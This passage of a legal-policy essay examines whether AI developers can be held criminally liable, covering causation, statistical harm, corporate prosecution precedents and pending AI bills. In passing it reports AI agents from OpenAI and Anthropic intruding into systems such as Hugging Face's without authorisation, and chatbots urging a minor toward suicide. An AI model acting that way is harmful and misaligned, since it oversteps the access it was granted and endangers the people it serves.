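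The court held that each fault had contributed "indirectly but certainly" to the situation that made the deaths possible. It rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation, because poor information and training helped explain them. This reasoning is easier under French law than under *Burrage*. In France, a company can be guilty of manslaughter if its ordinary negligence indirectly contributed to a death, whereas an individual who contributed only indirectly must have committed a more serious fault. The court also said that a better display would have allowed the crew to react correctly. An American court applying *Burrage* would have to ask whether the crew would actually have done so.

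The conviction is not final. Airbus (2026) said it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, and noted that the judgment contradicted the investigating judges' 2019 decision. Air France is also appealing, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In September 2026 a Paris court convicted another airline, Swiftair, of manslaughter over a 2014 crash that killed 116 people in the Sahel, and fined it the same amount (France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026)).

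French courts could apply similar reasoning to an AI developer that knew its safeguards were failing, played down the problem and did not warn the businesses using its model. But flight 447's pilots were trying to save the aircraft, whereas a user who decides to kill someone is not making a mistake that better information from the developer would have prevented.

### When the harm is only a statistic

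After an air crash, investigators can at least reconstruct a single chain of events, but for other products the only evidence of harm may be that more people get hurt when the product is in use.

Suppose ten million people use a chatbot for a year, and this raises the number who seriously injure someone from 100 to 130 (from 1.0 to 1.3 per 100,000). If all we know about a particular attacker is that he used the chatbot, the probability that he would not have seriously injured anyone without it is 30 out of 130, or about 23%.

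A civil claimant has to show a probability above 50% that the product caused the harm. If R is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it, the share of cases due to the product is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds 50% only when the product more than doubles the risk. In 1995 an American appeal court applied this test to claims that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The criminal standard, "beyond reasonable doubt", has no official number, but if jurors took it to mean 95%, the product would have to multiply the risk by 20.

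On this evidence alone, all 130 victims would lose in a civil or criminal court, although the chatbot caused 30 of the attacks. In the deterrence model, the developer's chance of having to pay is zero, so even a cheap safeguard that would prevent all 30 attacks is not worth its price to the company. Civil courts have occasionally relaxed the rule for this reason. In 2002 the House of Lords allowed workers who had developed an asbestos cancer to sue any employer that had materially increased their risk, because scientists could not determine whose asbestos had caused the disease. A similar exception would be hard to reconcile with the criminal standard of proof.

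The 23% may be too high if users could have found the same information elsewhere. Suppose researchers calculated the extra 0.3 by comparing the chatbot's users with people who had no help from any source. If the chatbot had refused, its users could still have tried a search engine. If 20 of the 30 extra attackers would have found what they needed there, a refusal would have prevented only ten attacks, and the probability falls to 10 out of 130, or about 8%. If the comparison group already had search engines, the 0.3 accounts for them and the 23% doesn't need this reduction.

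The figure can also be too low, because a chatbot might talk some people out of violence. If it prevented ten attacks and led to 40 others, the total would still be 130, but the chatbot would have caused 31% of them.

Real figures would be hard to get. If researchers compared ten million users with ten million similar people who did not use the chatbot, and counted 130 attacks in one group and 100 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. People who confide in a chatbot may also differ from those who don't.

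### Ways around the problem

Complicity is the best answer to the argument that the user chose to act, because the law of complicity exists for cases where someone else chose to commit the crime. The judges in *Kennedy* quoted Williams's line that "Principals cause, accomplices encourage". An accomplice's help need not have been necessary. In an Alabama case of 1894, a judge named Tally stopped a telegram that would have warned a man that killers were after him. The court held that Tally was an accomplice to the murder even if the man would have died anyway, because it was enough that he had made the killers' task easier. A developer charged with complicity therefore could not escape liability merely by showing that a search engine would have given the user the same answer.

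Complicity usually requires intent, which prosecutors would struggle to find at an AI company. It also requires a crime by someone else. Kennedy could not be Bosque's accomplice, because Bosque committed no crime by injecting himself. For the same reason, complicity would not apply when a chatbot's user harms only himself, or when an AI agent causes harm that no human chose. A legislature can fill part of this gap with a separate offence, as England has done for encouraging suicide.

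Logs help with a different part of the objection, that nobody can predict what a model will do, because a prosecutor can read the stored answer instead of having to predict it. They may also show whether the developer's model or the app company's instructions produced that answer. And they can provide evidence about one person instead of a statistical average. If a user writes that he has searched for days without success, gets the missing step from the chatbot and uses it an hour later, that sequence is much better proof of causation than a figure of 23%.

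In Carter's case, the court had what appeared to be the couple's entire text history but no recording of the decisive phone calls. The court relied on a message Carter sent to a friend two months later, admitting what she had said. A chatbot's log would usually contain what the chatbot said, but it could not show what the user would have done if the chatbot had refused. There may also be no log if the user ran an open-weight model on his own computer.

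When harm shows up only in statistics, complicity and logs may not help, and the better answer is an endangerment offence. Under drink-driving laws, for example, police do not have to wait for a collision or prove that alcohol caused one. Similarly, in *Burrage*, selling heroin was a crime with a sentence of up to 20 years whether or not Banka died of it, so the sale was still punishable even though the prosecution failed to prove causation.

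Punishing risk can also be defended on principle. If two developers knowingly release equally dangerous models, and someone uses one of the models to kill someone, the developers differ only in luck. An offence based on risk treats them alike. It also gives both a reason to take care before anyone is hurt.

However, most people think that causing a death is worse than nearly causing one, and the criminal law generally agrees. A death also gives a jury some evidence that the danger was real. Without one, the prosecution might ask jurors to convict based on experts' forecasts about a new technology. The prosecution must also still prove that the product created a serious risk. In the example, it would have to prove the rise from 1.0 to 1.3, then persuade a jury that three extra attacks per million users is serious enough to be criminal when the product is useful to nearly all of them.

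Even that argument does not arise when a company has a duty to test a model or report a danger. As with Gree's failure to report, the company breaks the duty whether or not anyone is hurt, so the user's choice, the other firms and the search engine are irrelevant. This also means that a conviction for skipping a test doesn't prove the company hurt anyone. A judge cannot fairly sentence the company for a death that nobody has proved it caused, unless the statute adds a further element, as Britain's self-driving law does for deaths linked to a false safety report.

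## Would criminal punishment be proportionate, and what would it discourage?

If a developer can be convicted of skipping a test when nobody was hurt, critics can fairly ask whether the offence deserves prison or a criminal record. They also argue that fear of prosecution would make developers secretive or too cautious. Some of these objections apply to any prosecution of an AI company, while others apply only to badly drafted offences.

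### Who deserves the blame?

Prison and the stigma of a conviction are supposed to reflect what a particular person did and knew. Suppose 300 people at Marlow AI, the invented developer, worked on a model whose safeguards turned out to be weak. One team chose the training data, another designed the tests, a third decided the results were good enough, and a committee approved the release. Each made a small judgment that looked reasonable at the time. Imprisoning the chief executive would punish one person for everyone's combined mistakes.

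This is a good argument against jailing people without proof of fault, as the food and drug misdemeanour allows. It is a much weaker argument against punishing someone at Marlow who knew that the safeguards failed and hid the results. That person is no less to blame because 299 colleagues also worked on the model. If sharing a decision among enough people removed everyone's guilt, a company could protect its managers by involving more people in each decision.

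Legislators can also match the penalty to the fault. A late safety report might lead to a civil penalty, a grossly careless one to a criminal fine, and a deliberately false one to prison. Legislators can make responsibility clearer by giving a duty to a named person, as Britain's self-driving law does. Someone who has agreed to certify Marlow's test results cannot say that the job belonged to another team. But punishing that person for a bad release would be unfair unless they had the power to stop it.

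### Can a developer know what is forbidden?

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 led to a ruling on fair warning, the principle that people should be able to find out what the criminal law forbids before it punishes them. As regulators began to investigate Enron, managers at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, told staff to follow the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents, and the staff then shredded large quantities of Enron papers. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding.

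The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen sincerely believed it was acting lawfully. The Supreme Court held that the statute covered only people who were conscious of doing wrong, since a manager who tells staff to follow a document policy is normally doing nothing improper. One reason it gave for reading criminal statutes narrowly was that people should have fair warning of what the law prohibits.

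If "releasing an unsafe model" were a crime, AI developers would have very little warning of what was illegal, because there is no agreed standard of safety. Marlow might run every test its competitors run and still be convicted two years later because a jury decided it should have run another.

However, the criminal law has never required complete precision. Justice Holmes observed in 1913 that a person's fate often depends on whether their estimate of some matter of degree matches the jury's later one. Dangerous driving is a familiar example. Detailed rules also have drawbacks, because a list of compulsory tests could be out of date within months, and a company could pass them all while ignoring a danger its own engineers had found. A reasonable compromise is to use general words such as "serious risk" only when the prosecutor must prove that the defendant understood the risk, and to give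 an exact definition of the duty when no such proof is required.

An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, goes further. It says that federal regulations run to more than 175,000 pages and that probably nobody knows how many crimes they contain. It discourages criminal enforcement of regulations and tells prosecutors to focus on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful. It describes strict liability offences as "generally disfavored" and recommends considering civil or administrative penalties instead. Agencies must publish lists of the regulations they enforce with criminal penalties, and new regulations of this kind should state the fault element for each part of the offence.

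The order would make it harder for a federal agency to create a strict liability offence for AI developers, but Congress could still create one by statute, and states could pass their own. The order also exempts laws and regulations related to national security, which might cover some rules on powerful AI models. Companies can't rely on the order for long, either. It renews a similar order from Trump's first term that the Biden administration revoked (Bragg, McQuaid and Reynolds, 2025, *Key Insights on President Trump's Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement*). Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could prosecute conduct that this one chose to ignore.

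### Would a conviction ruin innocent people?

Andersen's court victory in 2005 came too late to save the firm. It had employed 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron. By the end of August 2002 fewer than 3,000 were left, mainly to wind up its business, according to Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*. A felony conviction disqualified the firm from auditing public companies unless the regulator granted a waiver. Since then, defence lawyers have often warned that charging a company can destroy it.

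Brickey, a law professor, blames Andersen for its own collapse. Clients including Delta Air Lines, FedEx and Merck had left before the indictment became public, and the firm was preparing to lose up to a quarter of its American revenue even if it wasn't indicted. It had recently settled fraud claims over its audits of two other companies. It had received a deferred prosecution agreement in 1996, and it asked for another in 2002 but would not admit wrongdoing as a firm. This suggests Andersen might have failed anyway. But an accounting firm can survive losing a quarter of its revenue more easily than losing the right to audit public companies, so the prosecution probably made matters worse.

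In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) tested whether other companies had also failed because they were convicted. He found 51 publicly traded companies that American courts convicted between 2001 and 2010. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 were still in business and listed on the same stock exchange, and 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff concluded that their convictions were not the reason.

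The study shows that collapse is not the usual result of a conviction, but it cannot rule out occasional collapses. Even if 5% of convictions destroyed the company, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no such case among 51. Prosecutors may also have offered settlements to the companies that a conviction was most likely to ruin, leaving sturdier ones in the sample. Andersen was a partnership, so the study would not have included it. Markoff accepts that prosecutors should treat a company differently if a conviction threatens its core business.

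An AI developer does not currently need a licence to sell access to its models, so a conviction would not automatically close it down the way it could close down an auditor. Losing government contracts might seriously damage a developer that depended on them, and a court order withdrawing a model could hurt businesses that had built products on it. These risks are reasons to let judges and agencies choose the consequences of a conviction instead of making them automatic, but they do not justify sparing every large company from conviction.

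### Would people stop reporting problems?

In Arlen's model, a company may investigate less if prosecutors can use its findings to convict it. Aviation provides some evidence that individuals react similarly. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. FlightGlobal reported that the number of incidents reported by controllers halved after the prosecution began in 2000. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organisation, says reports "tumbled" after the controllers were convicted in 2002. It also describes the case as one of the only reported cases of its kind, so the evidence is suggestive but limited.

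Denmark took the opposite approach in August 2001, when it began requiring aviation staff to report safety problems but kept the reports confidential and banned prosecutions based on them. In the first two years, reports of operational problems rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The reports revealed many situations that could have put an aircraft or vehicle on a runway at the wrong time, and the authorities took action. Denmark changed several rules at once, so we cannot tell how much of the increase came from the protection against prosecution. The increase also does not prove that accidents fell.

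Reporting systems can protect people who report safety problems without giving them complete immunity. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Instruction on the investigation and prosecution of civil aviation occurrences* (2020) allows charges only for intent or gross negligence when prosecutors learn of an offence solely through a safety report. They cannot use the report as evidence against the person who wrote it, but they can use it as a lead and as evidence against others. The American system, which NASA runs, waives penalties only for inadvertent violations and does not protect reports of accidents or crimes.

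A similar rule could protect a Marlow engineer who reported a failing safeguard, but Marlow's managers might still prefer the engineer to keep quiet, because the rule would not necessarily protect the company.

Fear of prosecution can also silence advisers. On 31 March 2009, a panel of Italian experts met in L'Aquila to discuss a series of small tremors. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors charged six experts and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection department, with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. According to Eos, they alleged that the seven had assessed the risk inadequately and falsely reassured the public. In 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who then chaired the panel, resigned in protest.

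An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014, and Italy's highest court confirmed this a year later (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*). The appeal court cleared De Bernardinis, who had publicly played down the danger, over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13 (Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014)) and cut his sentence to two years. The highest court upheld his conviction. The prosecutor complained that the appeal ruling put all the blame on De Bernardinis and his department. According to Physics World, the trial judge had described the meeting as part of a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the head of that department.

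AI safety researchers also have to estimate risks that nobody fully understands. If an honest mistake could lead to a manslaughter charge, a prudent researcher might refuse to put an estimate in writing or might predict disaster every time. An offence limited to deliberately misleading statements would avoid most of this problem. But the experts in L'Aquila spent about two years as convicted criminals before the appeal court acquitted them, so the prospect of eventually being cleared on appeal may not reassure researchers much.

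### Credit for companies that confess

American prosecutors try to overcome companies' reasons for silence by rewarding disclosure. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced its first self-disclosure policy for nearly all federal corporate crime. Like the criminal division's policy of May 2025, it lets a company that reports itself and cooperates avoid prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still compensate victims and give up its gains from the crime. A company that cooperates and puts things right but does not qualify can usually expect a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the normal range, according to the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*.

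A company may still qualify to avoid prosecution after a whistleblower has gone to the Justice Department, as long as it reports itself within 120 days (National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026)). Staying silent is therefore riskier for Marlow's managers, because any engineer who knows about the problem could report it and start the 120-day period.

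The policy would help most if Marlow discovered, before anyone was hurt, that an employee had given a federal agency false test results. It offers less certainty after a death, because Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* lists severe harm among the aggravating circumstances. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors, who would bring most manslaughter cases. A company that reported a fatal failure to the Justice Department could therefore be giving evidence to Florida prosecutors.

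The policy also treats individuals very differently from how the Dutch aviation rules treat them. One of its stated aims is to help prosecutors pursue the employees responsible, so the engineer who made the mistake has a reason to hide it from Marlow. A law meant to get both engineers and companies to come forward would have to offer something to each. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its records and disclosed intrusions by its own models. If such a search led directly to charges, other companies might choose not to search their own records.

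Any offence that prosecutors can prove from a company's own records creates some of this pressure, so careful drafting can reduce the problem but not remove it. Making it a crime to conceal a known danger encourages companies to disclose what they know, but it doesn't stop them from avoiding finding out about dangers in the first place. Preventing that would require a separate duty to test.

### Who would prosecutors choose?

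Florida's and California's attorneys general are elected, and a case against a famous AI company attracts far more attention than one against an obscure company. OpenAI has already accused California of singling it out. American courts rarely stop a case because the defendant was singled out. Under a 1996 Supreme Court decision, defendants who allege selective prosecution must show that prosecutors spared others in a similar position and acted with a discriminatory purpose.

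Criminal liability could harm small developers more than OpenAI, although they are less tempting targets for prosecutors. Ford reportedly spent at least 50 times the prosecutor's trial budget defending itself in the Pinto case. Three people who publish an open-weight model could not afford such a defence, and might plead guilty to a charge that a larger company would defeat. The 2025 executive order similarly criticises complex regulations for favouring large companies with expensive legal teams and keeping out new competitors.

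Research on white-collar cases suggests that prosecutors consider how hard a defendant will be to convict. UVA Darden, a business school, describes a study that found limited budgets and concern about conviction rates make prosecutors less likely to charge executives. The executives they do charge are 12% more likely than other defendants to face jail, and their sentences are nearly eight months longer. The researchers attribute this to prosecutors bringing only their strongest cases against executives and putting more resources into them.

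A legislature could exempt small developers from paperwork offences while still punishing them for fraud or for knowingly helping a criminal. It could also require a senior national official's approval before a prosecution, as England does for corporate manslaughter. But no wording can eliminate selective prosecution, because someone must always decide whom to charge. Tax fraud prosecutions and civil lawsuits by state officials have the same problem, so it is more a reason to supervise prosecutors than to have no offence.

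### What might excessive caution cost?

Suppose Marlow has a medical chatbot that, over the next six months, would save 40 lives by spotting illnesses doctors had missed but cause ten deaths through bad advice. Marlow could fix the flaw by delaying the release for six months, but releasing the chatbot now would save 30 more lives than waiting. Prosecutors could name the ten people the chatbot killed, while nobody could identify the 40 who died because of a delay. Marlow's executives would receive only a small part of the value of the lives saved and might face prison over the deaths, so they would probably wait.

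A charge of recklessness should fail on these facts, because the risk was arguably justified. Executives might still not want to rely on that argument before a jury. A strict liability offence would be worse, since having saved 40 lives would be no defence.

Civil liability has also led to excessive caution. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over side effects had led two of the three American makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to leave the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation fund that did not require proof of fault. The danger of excessive caution is therefore an argument for limiting all kinds of liability, although the danger is greater when the penalty is prison, because nobody can insure against that.

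Prosecution may also discourage people from doing useful jobs. After the Dutch case and a series of long sentences over a runway collision in Milan, FlightGlobal warned that Europe's shortage of air traffic controllers could get worse. This was only a prediction, but AI companies might have similar trouble recruiting a safety officer who would be named in any future indictment.

### Are the penalties too small?

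Many critics of corporate prosecution complain instead that it is too lenient. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, calls the American system "more carrots than sticks", because it combines settlements with generous sentencing credits for compliance plans that have failed. He adds that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price. Investors may have expected the fines, or the fines may have been trivial. A $1 billion fine is only 0.2% of the value of a company worth $500 billion, and PG&E paid $3.5 million over 84 deaths.

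Coffee suggested in 1981 that companies could pay fines in newly issued shares. If a victims' fund received 5% of a company, every existing shareholder's stake would shrink by 5%, however large the company was. The company would keep its cash, so its employees and customers would be less likely to suffer. Such a fine can be large enough to matter without causing a collapse like Andersen's, although innocent shareholders would still pay for it.

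No fine or sentence can match the harm from a catastrophe, so Shavell's judgment-proof problem would affect even the richest companies. Suppose a $2 billion precaution would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would be worth $10 billion to the world but only $500 million to the shareholders of a company worth $500 billion, so they would rather not pay for it.

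Prison has a similar limit, because a director can serve at most one lifetime, whether the disaster kills ten people or a million. The director might also dismiss a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster as too small to worry about. For dangers of this size, prosecution is most useful before anything goes wrong, against people who falsify or hide test results that would have led someone to stop the release.

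## How could an offence for AI developers be written?

Politicians in Florida, Tennessee and the federal government have begun to propose criminal offences for AI companies. Anyone who drafts one has to decide who is liable, for what conduct and with what state of mind, whether someone must be hurt first, and how severe the penalty is. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses.

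### The bill on AI agents that hack

On 1 October 2026, the day after the Senate hearing on rogue agents, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The press release carried by Targeted News Service uses the word "announce", while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators had introduced the bill.

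The Stop Rogue AI Act is a separate bill, which House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). It would have a federal standards agency write guidance on finding, identifying and controlling AI agents. The guidance would be voluntary for most organisations (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026), and its sponsors have not proposed an offence.

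Hawley and Murphy want to close the legal gap that makes it hard to charge OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today" (Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

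Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes the bill's separate rules for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, and Murphy said executives might go to jail.

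"Reason to know" is a test for negligence. Two days earlier, Hawley had described a plan to make AI companies liable for what Roll Call called "reckless design". Recklessness is a higher test because it would require the company to be aware of the risk. Under the negligence test, OpenAI could hardly dispute that it had reason to know its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the jury, like the Pinto jury, would have no fixed standard for deciding that.

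The rule for operators is harder to interpret. Recklessness is a person's state of mind, so an agent can't be reckless in the legal sense. If "knowingly" applies only to running the agent, nearly every operator meets that requirement, and the prosecutor mainly has to prove that the operator was reckless. But in 葉's account, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew this in the Hugging Face case, so on that reading the bill might leave the gap open for operators.

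Bailey also pointed out that hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. If a company's conventional security scanner accesses a stranger's server because an employee mistyped an address, that is not a crime under the present Act, but the same accident by an AI agent might become one. Hawley and Murphy could answer that a scanner does not choose new targets by itself, so people who release agents have more reason to take precautions.

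### Florida's "practical control" proposal

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in a crime. The proposal would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes the system, including one with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The penalties would include fines, restitution to victims and a court-ordered monitor. A court could also suspend the company's business in the state.

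Uthmeier's office did not say what a company would have to know or intend, and WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* reported that nobody had yet drafted the legislation. Unless Florida calls a special session, legislators will not consider it before their regular session begins in March 2027, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

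Practical control is a sensible test for choosing defendants. If Marlow AI, the invented developer, licenses its model to a hunting app, the defendant would be whichever company could have changed the safeguard that failed. But the proposal also covers distributors, so it could include a business that resells access to Marlow's model but cannot alter it.

The missing fault element matters more, because if a chatbot "participates" in a crime whenever one of its answers helps, a company could be guilty because its chatbot told a robber when a bank closes. Uthmeier told reporters that he wanted to know how aware OpenAI's executives were of the crimes, so he may intend to require knowledge. An offence that required knowledge would add little to Florida's existing law of complicity unless prosecutors also no longer had to show that the company wanted the crime to happen.

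### Chatbots and children

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) has advanced further in Congress than any other federal proposal for a crime aimed at chatbot companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office. The bill reached the full Senate's calendar on 11 May, and senators do not appear to have voted on it since.

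The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains two offences. Both apply to anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" it does something forbidden. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or give them certain sexual material. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves, or carry out homicide or imminent violence. Neither offence requires harm to a child. The maximum penalty is a fine of $250,000 per offence, with no prison sentence.

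The committee narrowed the conduct covered by the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) and raised the fine. The original bill also covered people who designed or developed a chatbot, so an engineer could have committed an offence before anyone used the product. Its sexual-content offence applied even if the chatbot only posed "a risk" of soliciting minors, and its violence offence covered encouragement of users of any age. The maximum fine for either offence was lower, at $100,000.

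The new text could still make a company liable for a rare failure that it is already trying to fix. If a company with 100 million users learns that its chatbot has urged a child towards suicide in two conversations, it knows that the chatbot does this at least occasionally, and the bill sets no minimum frequency. The offence also doesn't excuse a company that is working as fast as it can on a remedy. Recklessness normally requires an unjustifiable risk, which would allow for that excuse, but a prosecutor who can prove knowledge does not need to prove recklessness.

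The bill would not have helped prosecutors in the Florida State University case either. The accused gunman was 20, and in the known conversations ChatGPT answered questions rather than urging him to attack.

Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493, introduced in December 2025, would punish individuals much more severely. It would make knowingly training an AI system to encourage suicide or homicide a Class A felony, with a sentence of 15 to 60 years. The same offence would cover knowingly training a system to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation or to act as a companion. Second-degree murder is also a Class A felony in Tennessee, while reckless homicide carries two to 12 years. An engineer who built a companion chatbot that hurt nobody could therefore face a longer sentence than someone who recklessly killed a person. The bill does not appear to have become law before the legislature's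 2026 session ended in the spring.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also called for criminal penalties, but does not appear to have introduced a bill that defines the offence.

### Laws with civil penalties

Existing laws for the largest AI developers mostly rely on civil or administrative penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

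These duties are close to the ones that worked in criminal cases about cars and dehumidifiers, but the penalties are low. SB 53's strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is about $58 million every six weeks. If delaying a release for six weeks cost a developer of that size a tenth of that revenue, or $5.8 million, the penalty for breaking one rule to avoid the delay could be much smaller.

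The European Union has set higher maximum fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer breaks its duties intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission does not have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and no executive can go to prison under these rules.

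Two American bills also rely mainly on tools other than criminal law. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products so that people could sue when one harms them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2025). It has been before the Senate Judiciary Committee since September 2025. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would make developers maintain the ability to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Companies would have to report certain incidents and preserve model weights and other records, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office). The bill concentrates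 on stopping the danger, but those records could later help a prosecutor.

California's AB 316, which LASST is using to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, differs in that it creates no duty. A defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame someone else. Copying this rule into criminal law would achieve little, because a prosecutor has to prove the defendant's fault anyway.

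| Proposal or law, and status | Who is liable | Conduct | Fault | Must harm follow? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (federal bill) | Operators and developers of AI agents | Running an agent that hacks; lacking reasonable safeguards | Operators: knowledge and recklessness. Developers: reason to know | Yes for operators; less clear for developers | Criminal penalties, possibly including prison |
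| Florida proposal (not drafted when announced) | Companies that own, control or distribute the AI | The AI "participates" in a crime | Not stated | A crime must occur | Fines, restitution, monitor, suspension of business |
| GUARD Act (on Senate calendar) | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available | Offering a chatbot that does specified things to minors | Knowledge or recklessness | No | $250,000 criminal fine per offence |
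| Tennessee SB 1493 (apparently not enacted) | Anyone who trains the AI | Training it for listed purposes, including companionship | Knowledge | No | 60 years in prison |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Large AI developers | Breaking safety, reporting or honesty duties | Not required for most duties | No | $1 million civil penalty per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large AI developers | Breaking similar duties | Not required for most duties | No | $3 million civil penalty for a repeat violation |
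| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers of general-purpose models | Breaking duties under the Act | Intention or negligence | No | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Developers and businesses that deploy AI | Supplying a harmful product | Varies with the claim | Yes | Civil liability |

### Legal shields and voluntary promises

Some legislators want to limit developers' liability instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish information about how the models work. A 2026 Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers from liability for disasters if they had published safety reports. Neither bill appears to have become law.

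The liability shields in both bills exclude recklessness and deliberate misconduct, so they could coexist with a crime of reckless release. A company that had only been careless would then not face prosecution or, in the situations the shields cover, a lawsuit. Supporters can argue that this encourages developers to disclose more. Opponents can object, as critics of the gun makers' immunity do, that a company that never pays damages for ordinary carelessness has less reason to buy cheap precautions.

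The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the White House issued an executive order on superintelligence and announced an accord in which AI executives committed their companies to safety values. The accord lists "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, said there was a growing understanding that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone.

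Breaking a promise of this kind is not in itself a crime, and an executive order alone cannot create a federal crime. But a written commitment might be used as evidence. If a company told customers that it was carrying out an audit it had secretly cancelled, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive, and prosecutors could consider fraud charges.

### Three ideas from legal scholars

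In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered the most radical design, convicting the AI system itself, for crimes that nobody could trace to a culpable person. They thought the law could answer the usual objection, that an AI has no guilty mind, roughly as it does for companies. A conviction might also acknowledge the victims' injuries and deter developers, who would not want to lose a valuable system.

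Abbott and Sarch still rejected punishing an AI directly. To do so, a legislature would probably have to give the AI some form of legal personhood, which could lead to claims that it should have rights as well as duties. Punishing the AI might also distract attention from the people who built it. They preferred smaller changes, such as new offences for people who misuse or carelessly develop AI, wider civil liability, and a rule that identifies a responsible person for each system. Their objection looks stronger for software that a developer can copy. Deleting one of OpenAI's agents would do the company very little harm, and a court could order OpenAI itself to withdraw a whole model.

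Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" proposal would use an AI system's behaviour as evidence without making the system a defendant. A court would examine how far the system pursued goals (a proxy for intent), how well it predicted consequences (a proxy for foresight) and what safeguards it had (a measure of care). It would then work out how the developer, the business that adapted the model and the user each contributed, and divide responsibility among them.

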